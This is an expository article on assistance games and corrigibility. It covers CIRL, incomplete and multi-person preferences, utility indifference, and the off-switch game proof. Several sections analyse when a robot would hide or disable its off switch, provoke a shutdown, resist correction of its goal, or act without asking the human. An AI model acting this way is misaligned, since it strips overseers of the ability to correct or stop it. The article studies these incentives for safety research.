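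Participants were impressed by how the assistant took corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too high, the human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the rest. One would expect this of a robot that treats the human's actions as evidence about θ. But the paper supports this only with examples and participants' comments, and the researchers did not measure how often the assistant responded this way. They also did not test shutdown. The players can only wait, move, place blocks and break blocks, so the human cannot switch the assistant off and the assistant cannot prevent a shutdown. The paper addresses the larger safety claim only by citing Russell's view that assistance games could be central to controlling superintelligent AI.

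The researchers also outline how to train a language model this way. A second model would play a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to weaken the incentive to deceive the user, but an assistant that could fool the judge would still benefit from doing so.

### Conveying a goal with one action

AssistanceZero takes the human's behaviour as given. Two papers from July 2026 return to the harder problem, in which the human chooses her actions with the robot in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the robot can learn everything it needs to know from a single human action.

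In one example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong block.

Consider first a "literal" robot, which interprets the human's action as if she were working alone, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. Someone building A alone would have to place her block at the side. Someone building B alone could start with either block, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b and it sees a block at the side, its posterior is

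b / (b + (1 - b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b = 0.2, the robot's posterior probability that she wants A is only 1/3, and it completes B by placing its block on top. If she places hers on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get A, however rational the robot assumes her to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot "incorrigible" in the short term.

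Their alternative, a "pragmatic" robot, assumes that the human anticipates how a literal robot would respond. This imagined literal robot sometimes chooses the worse response, and the method depends on that noise. With b = 0.2 and the noise level used in most of the researchers' plots, the literal robot places its block at the side 34% of the time if the human's block is at the side, and 88% of the time if hers is on top. Someone who wants B places her block on top, because she expects 1.76 from doing so and 1.32 from placing it at the side. Someone who wants A chooses the side, because she expects 0.68 from the side and -0.24 from the top. A robot that expects her to reason this way without error can identify the shape from her one block.

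The main theorem covers games the paper calls action-separable, in which this kind of reasoning gives each goal its own set of actions and the human loses nothing by using them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of the reasoning leads perfectly rational players of these games to a best pair of strategies. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a game qualifies and, if it does, computes the code that assigns actions to goals. The algorithm takes about as long as solving the game for a robot that already knows the goal.

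The method does not work for the sticker game. A human working alone would have no reason to prefer either colour, so the literal robot learns nothing from a sticker, and a human who anticipates this is indifferent between the colours. The method needs at least a slight difference between the actions, from which both players can work out the same code. The researchers compare this to a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting.

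Even in the block game, the human has to follow the reasoning. These are the average payoffs when the probability of A is 0.2 and both robots choose their best response without noise:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human signals her goal | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better with a human who knows the code and worse with one who doesn't, because it interprets a block at the side as a request for A even when she didn't mean it as one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that pragmatic robots are sensitive to such errors. They reply that a pragmatic robot is still more responsive to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome. However, she has that control only if she knows how the robot will respond.

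The difference in value she has to notice can also be tiny. For someone who wants B, signalling is worth 0.44 more than the alternative at the noise level above. If the imagined literal robot is ten times as sensitive to such differences, the advantage drops to about 0.0025. Perfectly rational players would still act on it, but real people might not.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot "corrigible" if the human can direct it to any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed beforehand. They prove that the robot is corrigible when the players are perfectly rational and the game is action-separable, and check this by computing the robot's beliefs in the block example, without human participants. They do not consider shutdown. A robot that is corrigible in their sense could still resist being switched off if being off is not one of the goals it considers possible.

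### Learning a code through repetition

The two players can also settle on a code by trial and error. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let them do this over many rounds. The human's preference can change from round to round, so the assistant has to learn how to respond to each of her actions rather than work out what she wants once.

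Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant sees the reward after each round. This is a strong assumption, because the human's reward is supposed to be private. In the sticker game, the assistant would find out that it had thrown away something precious only after doing so, and could then revise its reading of red.

Each player runs its own algorithm. The human's algorithm computes a good pair of policies, plays her half, and seldom changes its plan. The assistant's algorithm learns separately, for each human action, which response has recently produced the highest payoff, and adapts when the human's plan changes. Neither player needs to know the details of the other's algorithm. But because the human still has to run one, the method relies on a weaker form of the old assumption, that someone must program both players, though no longer with a common code.

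Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's average reward eventually exceeds or comes close to 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% mark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so playing 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of about 10. If the players agree beforehand on a way to encode assistant policies as sequences of human actions, the total grows no faster than about √T, and the same increase in rounds cuts the bound on the average by a factor of about 100.

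No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof uses games in which the human's actions serve only as signals. If she has k signals, the assistant can have at most k different responses, so the two must choose a set of responses that suits as many preferences as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists already knew that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% on that problem in general, under the same conjecture. Finding a good joint strategy can therefore be computationally hard even when the players share a payoff and a single planner controls both.

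A guarantee of 63% can also give weak protection against rare disasters. The paper scales rewards to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the garage's -50 becomes 0, switching off becomes 0.83, and the best sticker code averages 0.98. Sixty-three per cent of 0.98 is 0.62, or an average loss of almost 13 per shelf on the original scale. The assistant's learning rule prevents a result this bad because, in the long run, it does about as well as any fixed response. But this guarantees an average of only about 4 per shelf, which the robot could earn by ignoring the stickers and clearing every shelf.

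All these results require that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If preferences can depend on how the players have acted so far, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in some games no learning algorithm can match the best policies in hindsight. With three preferences and two signals, for example, an adversary who chooses the preferences can keep the pair at least 1/6 of a point per round below that benchmark, however long they play. Real people are not adversaries, but their preferences can easily depend on what an assistant has already done.

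The paper's guarantees concern reward, but it neither proves nor tests corrigibility. The human cannot switch the assistant off, and the paper mentions safety only to note that earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and others showed an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment.

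## When the human has no single, known reward

The tape in the garage was so informative because the human knew whether she treasured the boxes. Suppose instead that she hasn't opened them for years and has never thought about whether she treasures them. She leaves the shelf untaped. The robot expects an owner who treasured the boxes to tape the shelf, so it becomes certain that they are clutter and throws them out. If it had ignored the missing tape, it would have kept its 10% doubt, which might have been a reason to ask her.

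In a CIRL game, the reward parameter θ is by definition fixed and known to the human from the start. Real people can violate these assumptions in several ways.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn human values, argues that people don't have a complete reward function to reveal. They have partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each one, and the models are reliable only in familiar situations. Someone would have to construct an overall reward function from these pieces.

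In Armstrong's example, an AI asks a person what she really wants. She says money, and confirms it when asked if she is sure. An AI that assumes she knows her own reward has no reason to ask anything else, so it makes money at the expense of everything she forgot to mention. An AI that treats her answer as a simplification would ask whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her. Armstrong admits that this second approach might fail too. He also thinks the usual assumption that people know their own reward is harmless in many circumstances and leads to disaster only when pushed to extremes.

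A defender of assistance games can reply that a sensible robot wouldn't take "money" literally, because its prior would include many people who say "money" and mean what it buys. This helps, but the game also gives the robot a reason to treat silence about exceptions as evidence that there are none. Someone who knows her reward and wants to teach it would mention the important exceptions, but a person may also be silent because she hasn't thought of them.

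More observation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the human's view of the boxes depends on where she is. She tells the robot to throw them out when she stands in the doorway and sees no room for the car, but to keep them when she has one open on her lap. The robot assumes that there is one fixed θ and that her answers match it nine times out of ten. If it asks her only in the doorway, each answer multiplies the odds on "clutter" by nine, so three answers raise them from 9:1 to 6,561:1.

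If the robot asks equally often in both places, the answers cancel out and the odds return to 9 to 1, even after a hundred answers. Under either of the robot's hypotheses, the probability of such an even split is about 5 in 10²⁴, which is strong evidence that both are wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the robot will never conclude that her answer depends on the situation unless a designer has included that possibility.

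The designer could include it, since rewards in a CIRL game can depend on the state of the world, and the state could record where she is. This fits her answers perfectly, but it makes throwing out the boxes worth +10 while she is in the doorway and -50 while she has one open, so the robot does best to act before she sits down. Alternatively, the designer could assume that she treasures the boxes and impatience misleads her in the doorway, or that they are clutter and sentiment misleads her when she opens one. These two hypotheses predict the same answers in both places, so the designer can't tell them apart by collecting more answers, and someone has to decide which of her judgements should count.

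*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, concludes that preferences cannot be the target for AI systems with a broad scope, because preferences change over time and depend on context. The paper allows an exception for tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. This exception is close to Armstrong's concession and fits the evidence for assistance games so far. In the *AssistanceZero* user study, each participant had a fixed goal and knew what it was. An assistant that helps someone decide what kind of life to lead can't assume that the person's goal is fixed or that the person knows it.

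Hadfield-Menell can treat all this as a limitation of CIRL, the base case, and extend the model to a human who doesn't know her own preferences. The robot's payoff can then depend on preferences that she has but hasn't yet discovered. But if she has no preference until someone asks her in a particular way, the robot partly determines its own payoff by choosing how to ask.

### Options that a person cannot rank

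A person can also know exactly what she cares about and still be unable to rank two options. Her preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, she doesn't prefer either one and doesn't consider them equally good. If clearing the garage and keeping her father's letters were equally good to her, an extra £5 for clearing the garage would make her prefer that. If she can't rank them, she probably still won't be able to with the extra £5.

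Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added incomplete preferences to the off-switch game in *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* and developed the idea in a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, which the other player acts on. Here, the message is a set of choices the human has made between options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility (the papers' word for reward), then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or leaves the decision to her.

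The papers represent a torn person with several utility functions, such as one for space and one for memories. She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on all of them. In an example from the longer paper, one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 and another scores 7.25 and 1.79, so she chooses the first. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is lower than the first on one function and higher on the other, so she returns both when comparing them. After 100 such choices, a simulated robot recovers the shape of both functions, though it can learn only the order of the options on each function, not the size of the differences.

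Most systems that learn from preferences don't accept "both" as an answer. People who compare chatbot outputs for RLHF generally have to pick one. Benavoli and his co-authors model someone in this position as adding up her utilities with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. Suppose that throwing out the boxes is worth +10 for space and -6 for memories, and that her weight on space has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted total is then

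0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-6) = 2

on average, in favour of throwing them out. But it is negative whenever her weight on space falls below 0.375, which happens about 11% of the time. To a robot that assumes a single utility function, she looks like someone who values clearing the shelf at +2 and sometimes chooses wrongly.

If the robot is certain of the +2, it has no reason to ask. Acting at once is worth 2, while waiting is worth only 0.89 × 2 ≈ 1.8, because she will sometimes stop the action, which the robot treats as a mistake. Real mistakes have the same effect. The robot therefore acts without her on the decisions she finds hardest. The longer paper concludes that current alignment training is "flawed from the start". It shows that forced comparisons misrepresent people who are torn, but it has no data on how often chatbot raters are torn, so the size of the flaw is unknown.

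To remedy this, Benavoli and his co-authors propose letting the human say that two options are incomparable, and giving the robot a payoff with one number for each utility. If the robot waits, the human allows the new option only if it is better on every utility, and otherwise keeps the status quo. They claim that waiting for a rational human is then "never dominated", meaning that no alternative is better for her on every utility. They say this recovers the result for a single utility, where waiting for a rational human is at least as good as acting.

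The new claim is weaker than the old one. A robot that knows the boxes' scores can act, for a payoff of (+10, -6), or wait, for a payoff of (0, 0), because the human would stop it. Neither payoff is better on both counts, so the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. The paper adds a rule that the robot does nothing when it is undecided in this way, but the rule doesn't follow from maximising her utilities.

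When the robot is uncertain, even the weaker claim can fail. Suppose throwing out the boxes is equally likely to be worth (+10, -1) or (-1, +10). She would stop it in both cases, so waiting is worth (0, 0). Acting is worth (4.5, 4.5) on average, which is better on both utilities. The robot would therefore throw out the boxes even though it is certain she would say no and she never makes a mistake. The paper's proof assumes that waiting secures the better outcome on each utility separately, but her single decision determines both utilities.

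This doesn't depend on such a contrived belief. The papers use normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and if the two scores are independent, each with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 5.5, then waiting is worth only about 4.1 on each. By averaging the scores, the robot accepts a small loss for a large gain on her behalf. Someone with incomplete preferences has declined to make that trade, even if one could call it a favour to her.

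Benavoli and colleagues also consider a milder case, in which a person can't distinguish two options because their utilities are too close. If the robot waits for her to choose, the result is one outcome or the other, minus a small penalty for her imprecision. A robot that is certain of her utilities does better to choose for her when the options are this close, and loses nothing by asking her about larger differences. This is less worrying, provided the differences she can't detect are unimportant.

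*The Specification Trap* raises the more radical possibility that the human has no reward function at all. A robot that assigns probability 0.9 to "clutter" and 0.1 to "treasure" has left no probability for this case. Adding it as a third hypothesis doesn't help, because the robot needs a number for the reward to calculate an expected value. If it used 0, it would be assuming that she considers throwing out the boxes exactly as good as switching off, which is a claim about the reward she is supposed not to have.

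*The Specification Trap* says assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods, but argues that more evidence can't settle how to weigh conflicting values. For example, a content moderation system has to balance freedom of expression against users' safety. If Isaiah Berlin is right that such values have no common measure, there is no correct weighting for the system to discover.

The signalling-game papers suggest a partial reply. Benavoli and his co-authors distinguish how a robot learns from what it learns, and point out that it can use ordinary probabilities to learn incomplete preferences. A belief about several utility functions at once can describe someone who has no single ranking. *The Specification Trap* accepts that a robot could represent values this way, but argues that the problem returns when the robot has to act, because it must then weight the values, choose arbitrarily,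 or ask a human, and asking about every decision "does not scale".

In an assistance game, though, the robot is supposed to ask. Even if the human has no better basis for choosing than the robot does, the boxes are hers, so her arbitrary choice has an authority that the robot's lacks. The objection then becomes a practical one, that a person can answer only so many questions. It is strongest for a capable assistant that makes more decisions than anyone could review.

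### Several humans with different rewards

Most real systems affect more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that acts for any number of humans, each with a private reward. Hadfield-Menell and Russell are among the co-authors, so the framework's own developers had begun to work on the problem.

Suppose two people share the garage. Throwing out the boxes is worth +10 to one and -4 to the other, and keeping them is worth 0 to both. "The human's payoff" could now mean the sum of their rewards, in which case the robot should throw out the boxes (6 against 0). It could also mean the reward of whoever does worst, in which case the robot should keep them (0 against -4). Fickinger and colleagues mention both rules and leave the choice to the designer. Under either rule, the robot's payoff generally differs from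 each person's own, so the robot and the people no longer have a shared payoff.

Adding up rewards also requires a common scale. Multiplying all of a perfectly rational person's rewards by ten wouldn't change her behaviour, but she would count ten times as much in the sum. In part of their paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards add up to the same total. This makes the calculation possible, but it is a decision about how much each person matters, which the robot can't learn from people's behaviour.

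People also have a new reason to lie. Benavoli and colleagues show that when there is only one human, an honest message is always best for her, at least if she doesn't foresee her own mistakes. The message matters only when the robot acts without asking, and a misleading one could only make it act against her interests. With two people in the garage and a robot that maximises the sum, the second person can report -20 instead of -4. The sum is then -10, the robot keeps the boxes, and she is better off by 4. The first person can respond by claiming that clearing the shelf is worth 30.

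People can exaggerate through their actions too. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), studies robots that pool everyone's demonstrations, apply a standard form of IRL, and reproduce the average of what people show them. Suppose one person wants 20% of the shelves cleared and demonstrates exactly that, while a second person wants 60%. If the second person demonstrates 60%, the robot clears 40%. If she clears everything, the robot clears (20 + 100) / 2 = 60%, which is what she wanted. The paper proves that a computer can find the best exaggeration efficiently in general, so nobody can rely on computational difficulty to keep people honest.

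A demonstrator's incentive to mislead the robot depends on what the other demonstrators care about. In a simulation from the first paper, one demonstrator does best by being honest when the other demonstrator cares about similar features of a grid, but does better by misleading the robot when their interests are far apart.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from users' tweets. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. This shows that people will feed a system extreme inputs once they know it is learning. But Tay wasn't trying to infer anyone's reward, and the pranksters wanted entertainment, so the case is only loosely analogous to an assistance game.

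A better choice of rule can't solve the problem in general. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost any way of making a collective decision gives someone a reason to act strategically. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorems to robots that learn from several people whose demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. For each person to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a robot that doesn't randomise must either choose between just two outcomes or let one person decide. A robot that randomises can only mix rules of these two kinds. A majority vote between two options gives people no reason to lie, but it ignores how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

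Both papers look for a way around the problem by relaxing the condition that the demonstrations matter little. If people gain or lose by what they do while demonstrating, lying leaves them worse off during the demonstration. Suppose that three housemates vote on whether to throw out the boxes, move them to the loft or keep them, and the robot breaks ties at random. One housemate values these options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for the loft and one votes to keep the boxes. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.33 to her. She therefore lies and votes for the loft, which wins and is worth 0.4 to her.

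Now suppose she votes by dealing with an equal share of the boxes herself, so she also receives the value of her own choice. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, in this voting system, a third of possible preferences give a voter an opportunity to gain by lying when the vote has no direct consequences, and a ninth do when it counts as much as the robot's action. If people care enough about the direct consequences, nobody gains by lying.

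The paper calls such arrangements "collegial". One drawback is that people have to do a substantial share of the work themselves. The more a robot does for its users, the less they lose by misleading it, so this solution works least well for the most capable assistants.

Honest demonstrations may not be enough either, because they mostly show what each person likes best. Suppose one housemate values throwing out the boxes at 0.6, the loft at 0.4 and keeping them at 0, and another values keeping them at 0.6, the loft at 0.4 and throwing them out at 0. The loft has the highest total (0.8, against 0.6 for each of the others), but neither housemate will demonstrate it, so the robot can't distinguish them from two people who hate the loft. Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that watches perfectly rational people and then settles on one option. They prove that it loses nothing with one human,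 but that with several its total loss can grow in proportion to the length of the game.

The paper also proposes a remedy in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before. To keep influencing the outcome, she must choose her second favorite option, then her third, which reveals her whole ranking. The robot still learns only the order of her preferences, not their strength. The paper's guarantee on how far the result can fall short of the best total weakens as the number of options grows.

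## Corrigibility: why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

The proof that a robot in an assistance game accepts shutdown starts with the simplest case, a single human who knows her own reward. Suppose she has fitted the garage robot with an off switch. The robot expects throwing out the boxes to be worth 4 to her, and being switched off first to be worth 0. If it compared only these two values, it would do better to hide the switch. But the robot could also learn from her decision to use the switch, and the case for corrigibility is based on that.

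### What a corrigible machine has to do

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have reasons to resist. One reason, from Omohundro, is that a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off. Another is that if someone changes a machine's fixed goal, the machine will do worse by the original one. Suppose a robot's objective is to remove as many boxes as possible, and it finds out that its programmers only wanted a tidy garage. If they correct the objective, the robot will remove fewer boxes, which is worse by its present objective. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction or hide the need for one, even though it knows what the programmers meant.

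Soares and his colleagues concentrate on shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and the easiest to model. In their model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. They look for a utility function that meets four requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
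3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.

A machine that never did anything would meet all four, so they add that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. In their broader, informal description of corrigibility, the agent also must not manipulate or deceive the programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

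Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties to the agent's objective for tampering with the button, because the agent would still gain by avoiding correction and would therefore search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer an agent that never has an incentive to avoid correction.

### Making a machine indifferent

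The first serious proposal was to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI can still defect, but it must seize the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to seize the detonator.

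Getting the value exactly right is difficult. Suppose a robot with a fixed objective earns 10 for clearing the shelf, and there is a 10% chance that someone presses its button first. The designer gives it a reward for shutting down after a press. The robot can leave the button alone. It can also hide the button, which makes a press impossible but reduces the 10 to 9.9, or misbehave, which raises the chance of a press to 50% but reduces the 10 to 9. Its expected utility depends on the designer's choice:

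| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 9.9 | 14.5 |

If the reward is too low, the robot hides the button, and if it is too high, the robot provokes a press. A reward of 10 works because it equals what the robot would earn if nobody pressed the button. But that amount changes as the robot acts and learns, so a fixed reward won't stay right for long.

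Soares and colleagues (Armstrong was one of them) therefore use a reward that adjusts itself. Let a be the agent's action before the possible press, U_N its normal utility, and U_S a utility that favours shutting down. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] - E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of one. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f(a), so it does best to shut down.

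Under this method, the agent behaves before any press exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If it writes the software for a digger on a building site, it therefore won't spend even a minute adding a stop command. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose that its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation is then 10, and the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10. The agent therefore fails to meet the requirements on successors and on provoking a press. Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* lists among its aims that the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself, and an agent that won't spend time on a stop command doesn't meet that aim.

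Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took from this work that the best achievable result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That is weak protection, since even a small advantage in disabling the switch would lead the robot to do so. They wanted a robot that would be worse off if its switch stopped working, and they proposed making the robot uncertain about its objective to achieve this.

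Soares and colleagues had already considered such uncertainty and doubted that it would be enough. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal, which is the mistake its programmers want to correct. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* is uncertain about how much the human values its action, and it treats her use of the switch as evidence of that value. This avoids the problem in the example only if the robot's set of possible rewards includes the true one.

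### The off-switch game

Let U be the value to the human of some action that the robot could take. The robot moves first and has the same three options as in the garage. Both players' payoff depends on its move and on what she would decide:

| Robot's move | She would press the switch | She would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

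"Act at once" covers every way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch, hiding it, or clearing the shelf while she is out. Her wishes make no difference in that row because she has no chance to act on them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. If the robot waits, it receives U with probability π(U) and otherwise 0, so waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U]. They define the robot's incentive to leave its switch alone as

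Δ = E[π(U)U] - max{E[U], 0}.

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, which is acting at once if E[U] is positive and switching off if it is negative. The robot does best to wait when Δ is positive, and to act without waiting for the human or switch itself off when Δ is negative.

### Theorem 1

In this model, a rational human allows every action with U ≥ 0 and stops every action with U < 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, Δ is never negative, and is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

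The proof is short. If U is at least 0, she allows the action and the robot receives U. If U is negative, she stops it and the robot receives 0. In every case, then, waiting pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U, which is what acting pays, and never less than 0, which is what switching off pays. An option that is at least as good as another in every case is also at least as good on average, so

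E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max{E[U], 0},

and Δ ≥ 0. Now suppose both signs are possible. When U is negative, waiting pays strictly more than acting, and when U is positive, it pays strictly more than switching off. Its average is therefore strictly higher than either alternative's, so Δ > 0.

The garage robot's payoffs are these:

| Robot's move | Boxes are clutter (0.9) | She treasures them (0.1) | Expected value |
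|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | -50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The robot's expected payoff is 9 if it waits and 4 if it acts, so Δ = 5. Hiding the switch is no longer attractive, because it would lower the robot's expected payoff by more than half.

Waiting beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, here 0.1 × 50 = 5. It beats switching off by the average gain that she allows, 0.9 × 10 = 9. Δ is always the smaller of these two amounts, so here it is 5.

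The theorem depends on the assumption that the human never makes a mistake and always knows what the proposed action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues object in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier theory of this kind assumed humans know everything the AI knows.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a standard result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967, which Neth sets out. Suppose that someone can look at a piece of evidence E before choosing among several options f. Then

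Σ p(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum runs over everything she might observe and each maximum is over the options. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Looking can't reduce her expected utility, because whatever she sees, she can still choose the option she would have chosen anyway. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is negative.

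Good's theorem applies only if the person maximises expected utility and is certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The evidence must also be free, meaning that looking at it changes neither her options nor how much she values them. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a capable AI agent would probably assign some probability to updating incorrectly. It can then be rational for the agent to refuse free information.

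This is a fair objection to relying on Good's theorem, but it doesn't undermine Theorem 1 as stated. The proof involves no updating, because the robot hands the decision to the human and her choice takes effect under the rules of the game. Updating matters only if the robot has to make a further choice after hearing from her.

Neth notes that learning from someone and deferring to her can also differ when signals are misleading. A robot that merely listens to a human over a crackling line can allow for the chance that it misheard "yes" as "no". If it has committed to doing whatever it hears, it must act even on what it mishears.

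### Why a human differs from lightning

A shutdown is valuable to the robot only if it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which might also switch the robot off but knows nothing about the boxes. Suppose that lightning strikes one time in ten while the robot waits, and that otherwise the action goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6,

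which is less than the 4 from acting at once. A rational human also switches the garage robot off one time in ten, but she does so precisely when she treasures the boxes, and waiting for her is worth 9.

So the robot would give up to 0.4 of reward for a lightning rod and up to 5 to repair a broken off switch. This gives it a reason to maintain its own safety equipment, which Soares and colleagues include in their broader description of corrigibility.

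The comparison also explains why indifference seemed to be the best achievable result. If the human's choice is a random event with a fixed probability p of allowing the action, waiting is worth pE[U], which can equal but never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The robot has a positive incentive to wait only if it models the human as choosing according to what she values.

### How strong the incentive is

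Theorem 1 guarantees that Δ is positive for any real doubt about the sign of U, but the incentive can be very small. Neth repeats an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the range is -10 to 90, which makes Rob 90% confident she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking 40.5.

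The garage robot is also 90% confident, but its Δ is 5, ten times Rob's 0.5, because its possible mistake is much worse. If Alice doesn't want the hotel, she loses 5 on average when Rob books it, while she loses 50 if the garage robot throws out boxes she treasures. A confident robot can still have a strong incentive to ask, provided it takes seriously the possibility that a mistake would be very harmful.

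Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, waiting for a rational human is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. A few values show the pattern:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that U < 0 | Value of waiting | Better alternative | Δ |
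|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 1.40 | 1 (act) | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 1 (act) | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 3.06 | 3 (act) | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 (either) | 0.80 |
| -1 | 2 | 69% | 0.40 | 0 (switch off) | 0.40 |

The incentive, Δ, grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of the action moves away from 0 in either direction. It falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. With a mean of 1, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 cuts Δ by a factor of more than 90.

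This matters because the game assumes that asking the human doesn't lower her payoff. If the time and attention she loses to an interruption lower it by even 0.01, a robot with a Δ of 0.004 does better to act without asking. The garage robot would still ask if the interruption lowered her payoff by 4.

A designer can strengthen the incentive, Δ, by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with a robot that serves customers whose values vary. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her values, and the designer can program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule would give. The loss is greater when the robot has more options, because a robot that discounts what it knows about a customer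 often proposes the wrong action, and vetoing it doesn't get her a better one.

### A robot that is certain

The incentive disappears if the robot is certain of U. To see this, rewrite the definition of Δ. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each of them and taking the smaller answer, so

Δ = min{E[-U(1 - π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}.

The first term compares waiting with acting, and the second compares waiting with switching off. For a certain robot, U is a known number and the averages drop out. If U is positive, the first term is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive. If U is negative, it is the other way round. Therefore

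Δ = -U(1 - π(U)) if U > 0,

Δ = Uπ(U) if U < 0.

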